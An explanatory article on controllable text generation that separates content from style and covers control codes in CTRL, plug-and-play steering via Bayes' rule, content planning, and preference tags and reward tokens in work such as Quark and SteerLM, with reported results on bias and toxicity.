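# Separating content from style in text generation: control codes, plug-and-play steering and explicit planning

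## What content and style mean, and where a model can be told about them

Controllable text generation is the part of natural language processing that deals with getting a computer to write text that meets a stated condition. *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) lists several kinds of condition, including a topic, an emotion, a set of keywords and the order of events in a story. Most systems that do this are language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage one word at a time.

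Content is what a text says, and style is how it says it. By default, a language model has no separate step for deciding the content first, so each word it generates helps determine both. Writing that a kettle "died", for example, tells the reader that it stopped working and also sets a casual tone. Researchers have tried to separate content from style by labelling the training text, by steering a trained model as it generates text, and by planning the content before the text is written.

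### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns a probability to any text $x$. It splits the text into words (strictly "tokens", which are words or pieces of words) and multiplies the probabilities of each one given those before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as a first word, "kettle" 0.002 after "The", and "died" 0.1 after "The kettle". Then "The kettle died" has a probability of 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.1, or 0.00001. Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that define it, to give higher probabilities to texts people wrote.

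The program uses the same next-word probabilities to write. At each step, the network processes the text so far and computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute a score for every word in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then draws the next word at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats. *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation* (2021) treats this as two parts, a score function and a decoding algorithm that picks words by their scores. A control method can change the scores without changing how words are picked.

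A classifier is a model that takes a text and outputs the probability that it belongs to some category, such as positive reviews. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is under a language model, and is the inverse of the geometric average of the word probabilities. With the invented numbers above, "The kettle died" has a perplexity of about 46, the same as if there had been 46 equally likely words at every step. Researchers use low perplexity as a stand-in for fluency, but it is biased by style and can make a formal rewrite look less fluent than it is. *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a rare word such as "agreeable" scores worse than "good" for the same meaning.

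### The older division into stages

Earlier text generators did keep content and wording apart. Hua and Wang (2019), in *Sentence-Level Content Planning and Style Specification for Neural Text Generation*, set out the scheme, crediting McKeown (1985) for the division and Reiter and Dale (2000) for the account of systems built on it:

- **Content selection** ("what to say") picks the information to include.
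- **Text planning** ("when to say what") arranges it into ordered sentences.
- **Surface realisation** ("how to say it") turns the plan into finished sentences, with particular words and syntax.

Hua and Wang's example is a Reddit reply to the claim that the United States should cut off all foreign aid. The writer selects two points, that aid is a political bargaining chip and that the US once cut aid to Uganda over a planned law against homosexuality. The general point comes before the specific case. The wording is meant to persuade, and the reply ends with a plea to the reader to reconsider.

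Engineers built such systems by writing rules by hand from discourse theory and expert knowledge, or by training a separate statistical classifier for each stage on features they had designed themselves. The stages merged because an end-to-end neural model, which learns to go straight from input to output, avoids most of this work and produces fluent sentences. However, according to Hua and Wang, the output of these models is often incoherent or unfaithful to the input, and their workings are hard to interpret.

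Merging the stages also makes the output harder to control. In the staged design, the facts existed as data before any sentence was written, so a developer could replace the surface realiser without changing them. In a merged model, facts and phrasing pass through the same activations, with no obvious point at which to change one alone.

### Changing one and holding the other

*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) defines content as what a text conveys and style as how it conveys it. It also states the assumption behind most of the engineering, which is that if the two are separate, one can change while the other stays fixed. Content is a text's topic, facts, claims and events, and their order. Style is its wording, tone, formality, complexity and sentence form, with the content held fixed. To test whether a property belongs to content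 or style, one can rewrite a text so that the property changes and check whether the content stays the same.

Here is the test on a short product complaint.

| Version | Text | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint | This kettle is rubbish. It died after two days. | |
| Formal rewrite | The kettle is of poor quality and ceased to function after two days. | Wording and tone |
| Praise | This kettle is brilliant. It still works after two years. | The verdict and the facts |
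| New topic | This phone is rubbish. It died after two days. | The product |

A shop could process the same refund from the complaint or its formal rewrite, but not from the praise. Changing only the word of judgement doesn't turn the complaint into praise, because "This kettle is brilliant. It died after two days" is sarcasm or nonsense. The phone version keeps the style but changes the content, so topic is content.

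Formality is mostly style. Troiano and colleagues class it as a register, a variety of language that a social situation calls for, and people can change it on request. Jin and colleagues describe a corpus of about 50,000 sentence pairs that Rao and Tetreault made by having crowd workers rewrite informal sentences from Yahoo Answers in a formal way. But changing the formality of a sentence can also change its content. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "Come and sit!" becomes "Please consider taking a seat", which is closer to a suggestion than an order.

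Sentiment is harder to classify as content or style. Troiano and colleagues compare a sentence about a restaurant with "awesome pizza" to one about a restaurant with "awful pizza". The sentences seem to have the same style but opposite meanings. Troiano and colleagues agree with Tikhonov and Yamshchikov, who argued in 2018 that sentiment depends on what a text means, so changing the sentiment while keeping the meaning is a contradictory goal. That seems right when the sentiment is a verdict, but too strong when a writer adds feeling to fixed facts. For example, "the wretched thing died after two days" is angrier than "it died after two days" but reports the same event. So sentiment is partly content and partly style, in proportions that vary from sentence to sentence.

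Sentiment is the most popular task in research on changing style, which Jin and colleagues trace to the available data. Neural models need large collections of text for each style, and reviews on the site Yelp come with ratings that already separate positive from negative. Many researchers therefore adopted a data-driven definition, in which style is whatever differs between two collections and content is whatever they share. Under that definition even topic can count as a style, and there is a dataset for turning text about entertainment into text about politics. Jin and colleagues also use "style" in this broad sense, but they note that "attribute" is the wider term and classify sentiment and topic as "content preferences". "Attribute" is the safer word for any labelled property that a method tries to control, because it leaves open whether the property is style or content.

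People have run this test at scale on toxicity. In *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to remove the offence from English sentences while keeping the meaning. "So why would anyone believe this moron?" was rewritten as a question about "this person", and checkers accepted it as close enough in meaning, although it no longer gave the writer's opinion of the person's intelligence. Workers couldn't rewrite some other sentences, such as "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", where the insult is the message. They could decline a sentence because removing the offence would change its meaning, but the project paid for a refusal only when at least one other worker agreed.

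Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, repeated the exercise with native speakers of other languages and reported how many candidate sentences allowed a rewrite:

| Language | Toxic sentences | Could be rewritten | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% |
| Hindi | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| Arabic | 2,100 | 1,181 | 56% |

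These shares are weak evidence about the languages themselves. The German candidates included hate speech, while the project targeted only vulgar wording and excluded deep insults and hatred of groups. A single annotator handled each German and Hindi sentence, whereas the Arabic team voted. Even allowing for these differences, a large part of what people label toxic has offensive content that rewording cannot fix.

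Failing this test is usually called entanglement, meaning that changing the style also changes the content, or the reverse. Schoch, Du and Ji (2021), in *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets*, distinguish two forms. A rewrite can keep most of the details but alter the meaning, as with sentiment, or keep the meaning but lose details, as when a medical text for experts is rewritten for patients. In Hua and Wang's counts, opening paragraphs in ordinary Wikipedia cover 16.0 key phrases on average, while those on the same subjects in Simple English Wikipedia cover 11.1, which fits the second form. Different volunteers may have written the two versions, so the gap doesn't measure how much a careful simplifier would have to drop, but simple writing seems to include less content.

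### Bayes' rule, and three places to intervene

An uncontrolled language model supplies $p(x)$, the probability of a text. Control calls for $p(x \mid a)$, the probability of a text given that it has attribute $a$. Bayes' rule connects them, in the form that Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, use:

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x)$$

A classifier provides the factor $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that a given text has the attribute. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". The full rule also divides by $p(a)$, which is the same for every text and so does not affect their ranking. A good controlled text is both likely as language and likely to have the attribute.

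The table shows three ways of continuing "The kettle", with invented probabilities, when the requested sentiment is positive. The last column shows the products rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Continuation | $p(x)$ | $p(\text{positive} \mid x)$ | Product | Share after control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| broke after two days | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 11% |
| works | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 56% |
| is a joy to use | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 33% |

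The probability of the broken kettle falls from 60% to 11%. If the user wanted a cheerful tone, the rule produces it largely by replacing the broken kettle with a working one. The arithmetic is correct, but $p(a \mid x)$ scores cheerful facts and cheerful wording together, and the formula has no term for content that must stay fixed. Text style transfer, the task of rewriting an existing text in another style, does have such a term. Jin and colleagues write the task as $p(x' \mid a, x)$, where the source text $x$ specifies the content of the rewrite $x'$. When a model writes from a label and a short prompt, only the prompt specifies what content must stay fixed.

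The rule suggests two places to control the text. One is training, where developers can have the model learn $p(x \mid a)$ directly. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes this as the same product of next-word probabilities as before, with each probability also conditioned on $a$. The condition can be a control code, as in the model CTRL. Developers put a label before each training text, and users later supply one of those labels to get text of that kind. The list of labels is therefore fixed during training.

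The other option is to introduce the attribute during generation. Developers leave the trained model's weights unchanged (a "frozen" model) and use it to supply $p(x)$, while a separate attribute model, which may be a small classifier or just a list of words, supplies $p(a \mid x)$. Dathathri and colleagues' PPLM works this way. The approach is called "plug and play" because the attribute model can be replaced.

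Since the frozen model writes one word at a time, the rule has to work one word at a time too. *Air-Decoding* (2023), which presents a method of this type, gives the derivation. Apply Bayes' rule to the next word $x_t$, with the earlier words $x_{<t}$ as given:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = \frac{p(a \mid x_{1:t})\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

The denominator depends only on words already written, so it is the same for every candidate and can be ignored. Each candidate's probability is then proportional to the model's ordinary next-word probability times the attribute model's score for the text with that candidate added. *Air-Decoding* raises the attribute model's score to a power $\omega$, which controls the strength of the steering. At zero, the model's ordinary probabilities are unchanged, and larger values favour the attribute more. One difficulty is that the attribute model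 has to score unfinished text, even a fragment like "The kettle" that has no sentiment yet.

A plan made first is the remaining place to intervene, and it comes from splitting up $p(x)$ itself. *Narrative Text Generation with a Latent Discrete Plan* (2020) generates short stories from a title $t$ by way of a sequence of anchor words $z$, one for each sentence. One part of the model, $p(z \mid t)$, produces the anchor words, and another, $p(x \mid t, z)$, writes the story from the title and the anchors. Summing over all possible plans gives back the probability of the story:

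$$p(x \mid t) = \sum_z p(z \mid t)\; p(x \mid t, z)$$

In this system $z$ is a latent variable, meaning that it is not in the training data and the model has to infer it. Other neural planners, including Hua and Wang's, learn from plans that researchers have extracted from the text beforehand. Both approaches restore the older separation between planning and surface realisation, now within a neural network. A developer can then add a style label $a$ to the second factor alone, giving $p(x \mid t, z, a)$, and change $a$ while keeping the content $z$ fixed.

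## Control codes: labels learned in training

Control codes let a model learn $p(x \mid a)$ directly from labelled examples, so generation needs no separate classifier. However, every training text needs a label, and the model learns whatever the texts under one label have in common, including features the developers did not intend to control.

### Six labels on film reviews

Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, tried this on film reviews. They used 2.8 million sentences from Rotten Tomatoes to train a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier words. Each sentence had four style labels and two content labels. The network stored 20 numbers for each possible value of a label. At every step, it received the 120 numbers for the sentence's six label values, together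 with 256 numbers for the previous word.

Ficler and Goldberg had too many sentences to label by hand, so they took two of the labels from the site's records and derived the other four from the text with simple rules. They then had the trained model generate sentences with given labels and checked the results.

| Label | Kind | Rule for labelling the training sentences | Output that matched the request |
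| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal voice | Style | Contains "I" or "my" | 100% (99.85% when not requested) |
| Descriptive | Style | At least 35% adjectives | 85.7% (96% when not requested) |
| Length | Style | Word count | 97.4–99.8%, within two words of the range |
| Theme | Content | Word lists for plot, acting, production and effects | 91.7–99.9% |
| Professional | Style | Author is a critic or a "super-reviewer" | 72.1%, judged by people |
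| Sentiment | Content | Score of the whole review | 63–86.3%, judged by people |

The first four results are less impressive than they look, because the same rule was used to label the training sentences and to score the output. For example, any sentence containing "I" counts as personal. For the last two labels, people picked the more professional or more favourable sentence from each pair, so guessing would have scored 50%. Crude labels also hurt the sentiment result, because each sentence was given the score of its whole review, and favourable reviews contain complaints.

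Perplexity also indicates that the model relied most on labels that correspond to a few visible words. Reversing the personal label raised perplexity on unseen sentences from 23.3 with the correct labels to 27.5, while reversing the sentiment label raised it only to 24.3.

A developer could instead train a separate model for each kind of sentence. This worked better in some of Ficler and Goldberg's tests when only one or two labels were specified and many training sentences matched them. But the six labels allow 480 combinations, and each added label leaves a separate model with less text to learn from, while a single labelled model learns from the whole training set.

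A model trained with labels can also combine them in ways it did not see in training. Ficler and Goldberg removed all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot, retrained the model, and asked it for that combination. Every output was personal, and 82.4% were about the plot, compared with 97.8% for the model that had seen such sentences. So the model had learned the two labels partly separately, though the content label had less effect in the new combination.

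None of this shows that the style can change while the content stays the same. "Positive, about the acting" doesn't specify the film, the actor or the reason for the praise, so the model can fill them in differently each time. Ficler and Goldberg list finer control of content, with the style still adjustable, as a remaining challenge.

### How CTRL learns its codes

Keskar, McCann and colleagues at the software company Salesforce applied the idea to general text in *CTRL* (2019). They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters (stored weights) for about two weeks on 140 GB of text, including Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books, Amazon reviews, news, web pages and 45 Reddit forums. According to Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, the model has more than 50 codes and was the largest language model publicly released up to then.

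Almost all the codes come from information that already accompanied the text. Keskar and colleagues prepared it as follows:

1. They gave each source a domain code. Amazon reviews became `Reviews`, the forum r/nosleep became `Horror` and r/legaladvice became `Legal`.
2. They inserted secondary codes where these applied, often at the start of a document. A review could have `Rating:` and a score from 1.0 to 5.0, a Reddit post had `Title:` or `Text:`, and a web page had its address.
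3. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the domain code first in every sequence.

CTRL is a transformer, a network that computes the activations at each position from those at all earlier positions, so a code at the start of a sequence can affect every word that follows. Every training sequence starts with its main code, but the secondary codes are not repeated in this way. If a long review runs over into a second sequence, that sequence still begins with `Reviews` but may not contain the rating.

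Training reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the words that people actually wrote. With $c$ for the code, $k$ for the training sequence, $i$ for the position in it and $\theta$ for the weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(x_i^k \mid x_{<i}^k, c^k)$$

This is the ordinary language-model loss with $c$ added to the condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that "is" follows "A knife" 30% of the time in reviews and 5% of the time in horror stories, and that the two sources are equally common. Without codes, a model's best estimate is the average, 17.5%, which gives a loss of 1.74 each time the word appears in a review. A model given the code can assign 30%, which lowers that loss to 1.20. A model can use the code in this way whenever the sources differ, and the formula doesn't distinguish differences in subject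 from differences in tone.

### What changes when the code changes

Keskar and colleagues report no measurement of how often CTRL's output matches its code. They print samples, several of which continue the same prompt under two codes:

| Prompt | Code | What CTRL wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A knife | Horror | A knife strikes, a woman screams, and a weeping spider digs into her foot |
| A knife | Reviews | A review, rated 4.0, of knives that a husband uses on chicken and beef |
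| My neighbor is | Relationships | A complaint that friendly neighbours have started acting like jerks |
| My neighbor is | Legal | An account of a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool |
| Anarchism is | Wikipedia | A definition, with the history of the term and its schools |
| Anarchism is | Books | An appeal by a believer to wait patiently for anarchism's time |

Keskar and colleagues describe most of their codes as setting the overall style of the text, but the codes also change nearly all of the content. Each code selects a genre, which has its usual subjects as well as its usual wording. The two knife texts both feature a knife but have no events in common, so the `Horror` code would not help a reader who wanted the review told in a frightening tone. The anarchism samples also differ in position, since the encyclopedia text describes the doctrine and the book text argues for it.

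Adding a rating narrows the output further. After `Reviews` and a rating of 5.0, CTRL generated a review praising a hair product for leaving curls soft and light. After a rating of 1.0, it generated one calling a purchase a waste of money because the case was flimsy and the screen protector didn't fit. The rating changed both the verdict and the supporting facts, as in the kettle example. The products also differ, but that may be chance because CTRL had no prompt in these samples.

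Web addresses are the most flexible codes. Each page in CTRL's web collection began with its own address, which often names the publisher, the date, the section and a few words of the headline. Users can make up addresses of the same form. Keskar and colleagues wrote a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year:

- For 2007, CTRL wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair.
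- For 2014, it wrote about Barack Obama and David Cameron.
- For 2018, it wrote about Donald Trump and Theresa May.

A control code makes some content more probable but doesn't ensure that it is accurate. The model had learned only roughly which names go with which years. The invented address is dated 20 September 2007, but Blair had left office that June. The 2018 article announces the first meeting of Trump and May, who had already met in January 2017.

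Other parts of an address have similar effects. The words "star-spotted" produced an astronomy story in a CNN address and a story about a sighting of the actress Winona Ryder in an entertainment site's address. A CNN address for an interview with George Clooney produced an article about his acting when the section was "style" and one about the Trump administration when it was "politics".

### Running the codes in reverse

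Since CTRL gives the probability of a text under each code, Bayes' rule can turn the question round and ask which code best explains a given text:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c)$$

Keskar and colleagues call this source attribution. The model scores the text under each domain code, and the codes are ranked by score. If a sentence about unpaid rent is ten times as probable under `Legal` as under `Fitness`, then `Legal` scores ten times as high, provided that the prior $p(c)$ is the same for both. Keskar and colleagues used the same prior for every code because setting it to each source's share of the training data ranked the largest sources too high.

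The ranking is sensitive to a single full stop, as their own examples show:

| Text | Top three sources with a full stop | Top three sources without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global warming is a lie | r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy, r/science | r/eli5, r/science, r/unpopularopinion |
| Global warming is a real phenomenon | OpenWebText, r/changemyview, r/science | r/eli5, r/science, r/changemyview |

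The forum r/eli5, short for "Explain like I'm five", is for simple explanations of hard subjects, and OpenWebText is the collection of web pages. Salesforce's explanation of the effect is that the version with the full stop is a finished statement, while the other may go on. The arithmetic supports this, because the full stop is an extra token that multiplies each code's score by the probability of stopping there under that code. For r/eli5, that probability must be low enough to move the forum from first place out of the top three.

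Attribution finds the control code under which a text is most probable. Salesforce describes it as finding the training source that most influenced the text, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports. For "I don't think women should be allowed to vote", the top two sources were r/christianity and r/atheism, whose members disagree about many things but discuss many of the same subjects. Keskar and colleagues warn against treating the ranking as evidence of truth, and observe that contradictory statements often have the same source because they appear in the same arguments. In these few examples, the codes seem to be tied more closely to topic than to opinion.

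### The same prompts under different codes

In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) provide some measurements of the average size of these effects, which printed samples cannot show. They built 23,679 prompts to test language models for social bias, each one the first six to nine words of a Wikipedia sentence, such as "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able". They ran CTRL on all of them under three codes: `Wikipedia`, `Thoughts` (from the forum r/showerthoughts) and `Opinion` (from r/changemyview). Classifiers then scored the continuations, with the original Wikipedia sentences as a baseline.

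The first three columns of the table below are for prompts about African Americans. "Regard" is a classifier's judgement of how favourably a text presents a person or group. The last column is for prompts about professions, and compares the number of texts with mainly male wording to the number with mainly female wording, averaged over four groups of professions.

| Text | Positive regard | Negative regard | Expresses fear | Male-to-female ratio |
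| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia code | 21.8% | 25.0% | 7.4% | 2.94 |
| Thoughts code | 10.5% | 32.0% | 12.2% | 2.15 |
| Opinion code | 12.0% | 34.1% | 11.2% | 1.85 |
| Human-written Wikipedia | 25.4% | 13.8% | 6.7% | 2.29 |

Changing the code from `Wikipedia` to `Thoughts` halved the share of favourable texts about the same people. The regard figures for prompts about European Americans were within about a percentage point of these, so the choice of code mattered far more here than the group in the prompt. But the code made little difference for prompts about male actors, where the share of favourable texts was 35.9% with `Wikipedia` and 35.1% with `Thoughts`.

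On gender the order is reversed, and the `Wikipedia` code is the most lopsided of the three. Most of the imbalance comes from science and technology. Out of 4,153 texts there, the `Wikipedia` code produced 145 with male wording and 18 with female wording, while the `Opinion` code produced 92 and 20. The two codes therefore differ mainly in how many texts have male wording. One published continuation suggests a reason. After a prompt about the pioneers of security engineering, the `Wikipedia` code produced a sentence about a man who had developed an early computer model. If that is typical, the code made the output more like the encyclopedia's many biographies, most of which are of men. A user who chose the code for its neutral tone would also get this imbalance without asking for it.

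There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. All the prompts come from Wikipedia, which CTRL saw in training under the `Wikipedia` code, so the task was easier with that code than with the other two. The classifiers are also imperfect. Dhamala and colleagues checked three of their measures, not including regard, against human ratings. The correlation was about 0.9 for gender but only 0.52 for sentiment and 0.58 for toxicity.

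A prompt taken from a different kind of text can largely cancel the effect of a code. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared CTRL's code for Wikipedia with `Links`, its code for web pages. With no prompt, the Wikipedia code produced clearly less toxic text. They then used the first halves of sentences from web pages as prompts, generated 25 continuations of each, and used an automatic detector to identify toxic ones. At least one continuation was toxic for 44% of harmless prompts under the Wikipedia code and 50% under `Links`. For toxic prompts, the figures were 82% and 85%. CTRL uses the same weights for every code, so even under the Wikipedia code, a few words in the style of other web text can lead it to produce more of that text.

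### Codes for topic, side and argument

Developers can also use codes to control content deliberately. In *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) trained CTRL further to write one-sentence arguments from a code that specifies a topic, a side and an aspect, which is the consideration the argument rests on. The code "Nuclear Energy CON cancer" yields a claim that people who live near nuclear plants are more likely to develop cancer.

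Websites don't label their sentences this way, so Schiller and colleagues had to produce the labels. They searched web pages and Reddit comments for eight disputed topics and used an existing classifier to find arguments and identify whether each supported or opposed its topic. To label the aspects, they paid crowd workers to annotate 5,032 arguments, trained a detector on those annotations, and ran it on the remaining arguments. This produced 1.6 million labelled sentences from each source, and they trained a separate model on each source's sentences.

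The requested aspect, or a synonym, appeared in 79% of the arguments from the Reddit model and 74% of those from the web model. For a third model, trained for comparison on web sentences that were not grouped by aspect, the figure was 8%. The aspect words did occur in its training text, but 79% of them occurred in only one argument. To work as a control code, a word has to precede enough training examples, not just appear somewhere in the data.

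The models also usually argued the requested side, but Schiller and colleagues checked this with the same classifier that had labelled the training sentences, so the models would get credit for reproducing its mistakes. Even so, the classifier labelled about 14% of the Reddit model's output and 16% of the web model's as non-arguments.

Changing the side while keeping the topic and aspect fixed produces a counter-argument. Schiller and colleagues wrote that school uniforms are expensive and affect pupils' individuality. Their detector found both aspects, and the model replied to each under the code for the opposite side. One reply said that a uniform costs little more than a regular shirt and shorts, and the other that uniforms help students feel comfortable about expressing their own style. This is finer control of content than CTRL's original codes allow, but the codes still don't determine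 which facts the model states. In reply to the objection that nuclear waste stays radioactive for thousands of years, the code specified a favourable sentence about radioactivity, and the model supplied the claim that the waste decays in about 300 years.

In *PatentTransformer-2*, Lee and Hsiang (2020) trained models on US patents, with tags that mark each passage as a title, an abstract or a claim, and further tags for the step from one to the next. A user enters a few words, and the model completes a title, writes an abstract from the title, and then writes claims from the abstract. The tag sets only the form of the next passage, and the content comes from the passage before it. This comes closer to separating form from content than anything in CTRL's samples. But the method depends on patents stating the same invention several times in different forms, and the model can still add details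 at each step.

### Fixed lists, tagged data and inherited habits

Users can't add new codes without further training. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) gave CTRL topic codes it had never seen and found that it struggled to write on those topics, even though it had trained on many others. Schiller and colleagues added codes through further training in about five days on a single processor, but each extension needs its own labelled text. Web addresses used as codes are less restrictive, because users can build new ones from familiar parts.

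Control codes need labels, so tags that the data already has are convenient, and web addresses are the most plentiful. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) returned to them to speed up training. Each page's address was placed before its text, and a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinary one on standard tests with 33% less data. The last 10% of training left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. Real or invented addresses could still steer it afterwards.

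Training with labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on artificial languages whose hidden structure the researchers knew. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short opening, presumably because the labels had always supplied them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) sums up the finding by saying that labels help only when the prompt is long enough to reveal those properties, and cautions that such labels never capture everything about real text.

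A model also learns to associate a control code with features of the training data that nobody chose the code to represent. Keskar and colleagues noticed this when they asked CTRL for sentences paired with their translations. Under the `Translation` code, which they ran with English and French, each pair was unrelated to the one before, because the translation data consisted of single lines in shuffled order. Under `Diet`, from a forum about low-carbohydrate eating, pairs in English and German formed a connected text about losing weight, because the forum's posts ran over several lines.

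The same thing happens to attributes that users would expect to work anywhere, such as a positive tone. Krause and colleagues had CTRL continue 50 passages from the openings of book chapters, using its codes for good and bad reviews. People rated the tone of the continuations from 1 to 5, giving 2.86 for the positive code and 2.90 for the negative one. The codes made practically no difference to the tone, but they did affect the genre. Raters said that 29% of the positive continuations and 32% of the negative ones resembled Amazon reviews, compared with 8% for GPT-2, a similar model without codes.

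A smaller model that Krause and colleagues trained on labelled film reviews did change its tone, scoring 2.50 with the negative code and 3.13 with the positive one. But more than half of its continuations read like film reviews. In the training data for both models, the sentiment codes appeared only before reviews.

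## Codes that mark text as good, bad or harmful

CTRL learned its sentiment codes only from reviews, because only reviews came with ratings. A developer with a program that scores text can instead label every sentence in a training set, whatever its source, with a judgement such as "good" or "harmful". The model trains on all the labelled text, and the user asks for good text by giving the model the "good" label.

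### Tagging every sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this on three kinds of unwanted text. They trained small models with 124 million parameters from scratch, each on 3.3 billion tokens of general text or Python code. Before training, they scored the data automatically and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of each sentence of prose or line of code.

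| Unwanted text | Scorer | What earned a "bad" tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic language | Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments | A toxicity score over a set threshold |
| Personal information | Scrubadub, which detects email addresses, phone numbers and names | Any detected item |
| Untidy code | A checker for PEP 8, the Python style guide | Any violation |

With $c^i$ for the tag on segment $x^i$, training raises the value of

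$$\log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

Korbak and colleagues' model learns to predict the good and bad tags as well as the text, whereas CTRL's loss uses the code only as a condition. Their model therefore becomes a rough classifier of its own text. To generate text, they started with the good tag and set the probability of the bad tag to zero at every step, so the model could not switch to it. They found that tagging each segment worked much better than giving a whole document one tag, as CTRL does.

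An alternative to tagging is to filter out the bad text. Korbak and colleagues tested a version in which a program discarded every document whose average score fell below a threshold, and the model trained repeatedly on the rest until it had processed the same number of tokens. This kind of filtering discards good sentences along with the bad documents that contain them and misses bad sentences in the documents it keeps, whereas tagging keeps all the text.

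The average toxicity score of the models' unprompted text was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with tags. The model trained with tags produced 1.3 detected items of personal information per 1,000 characters. Adding tags only for the second half of training gave 1.8, and adding them only for the last tenth gave 2.3. Tags also reduced code-style violations, though filtering reduced them further. In each of the three tests, the scorer that tagged the training data also graded the output.

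Tagging reduced capability only slightly for prose. The tagged models were slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, although their text was less varied. The loss was larger for code, where the tagged model solved fewer programming problems than the ordinary one. Filtering did better than tagging on that test when each model had 100 attempts per problem. But for both code and personal information, filtering did worst of all the methods on a broader measure, how closely a model's probabilities matched those of the much larger GPT-3.

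### Reward tokens

A scorer can also tag text that the model itself has written. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used this to change a model that had already finished its training, a large version of GPT-2. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. The model continues a set of prompts, and a scorer rates each continuation.
2. A program sorts the continuations by score and divides them into five equal groups, each with its own tag, called a reward token.
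3. The model trains on all five groups, with the group's token in front of each example.
4. The model writes new continuations under the top group's token, and these join the pool.

For a prompt $x$, a continuation $y$ and the reward token $r_k$, training in the third step maximises

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)$$

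The first term trains the model to imitate the text in each group. The second penalizes it for departing from the original model $p_0$. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations of each. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the prompts, compared with 3.5% for Quark and 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that raises a model's score without using tags. Quark also stayed closer to GPT-2's fluency, with a perplexity of 12.5, compared with 14.3 for PPO and 11.3 for GPT-2. But when readers compared Quark's continuations with PPO's, they judged Quark's less toxic in 12% of pairs and PPO's less toxic in another 12%, and saw no difference in the rest, so Quark's advantage in toxicity may exist only in the automatic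 scores.

Quark's reward tokens changed tone more reliably than CTRL's codes. After negative prompts, 46.6% of Quark's continuations were positive, compared with 18.9% for CTRL with its positive code. Quark had been trained on prompts of this kind, which gave it an advantage.

The low-scoring groups were useful for training. When Lu and colleagues trained the model on the top group alone, it wrote toxic text for only 1.4% of prompts, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the number of different two-word sequences, relative to length, fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to a narrow set of examples. Text with a bad score still contains ordinary grammar and vocabulary, and tagging it lets the model learn these without making bad text more likely under the good tag.

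### Several scores at once

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, extended the labels to several attributes and used them to turn a language model into an assistant. Their starting point was Open Assistant, a collection of conversations in which people had rated the replies. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained one model to predict seven scores for a reply, each from 0 to 9: quality, helpfulness, humour, creativity, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness.
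2. This model rescored the Open Assistant replies, which evened out differences between raters, and scored a larger collection that had no ratings.
3. They trained a second model, with 43 billion parameters, to write each reply from the prompt and its scores.
4. The second model wrote new replies with quality set to 9. The first model scored them, and the second trained again on the results.

GPT-4 then graded the answers to 80 questions. SteerLM scored 104.2% of the total for ChatGPT-3.5, a leading assistant at the time. The labels accounted for most of the improvement. The same base model reached 79.7% when trained on Open Assistant without scores, and 96.2% with the human ratings added. Twelve human judges also preferred SteerLM to ChatGPT-3.5, with an estimated win rate of 59%. SteerLM's answers were longer, averaging 1,906 characters against 1,193. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers,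 so asking for high quality may partly have meant asking for more content.

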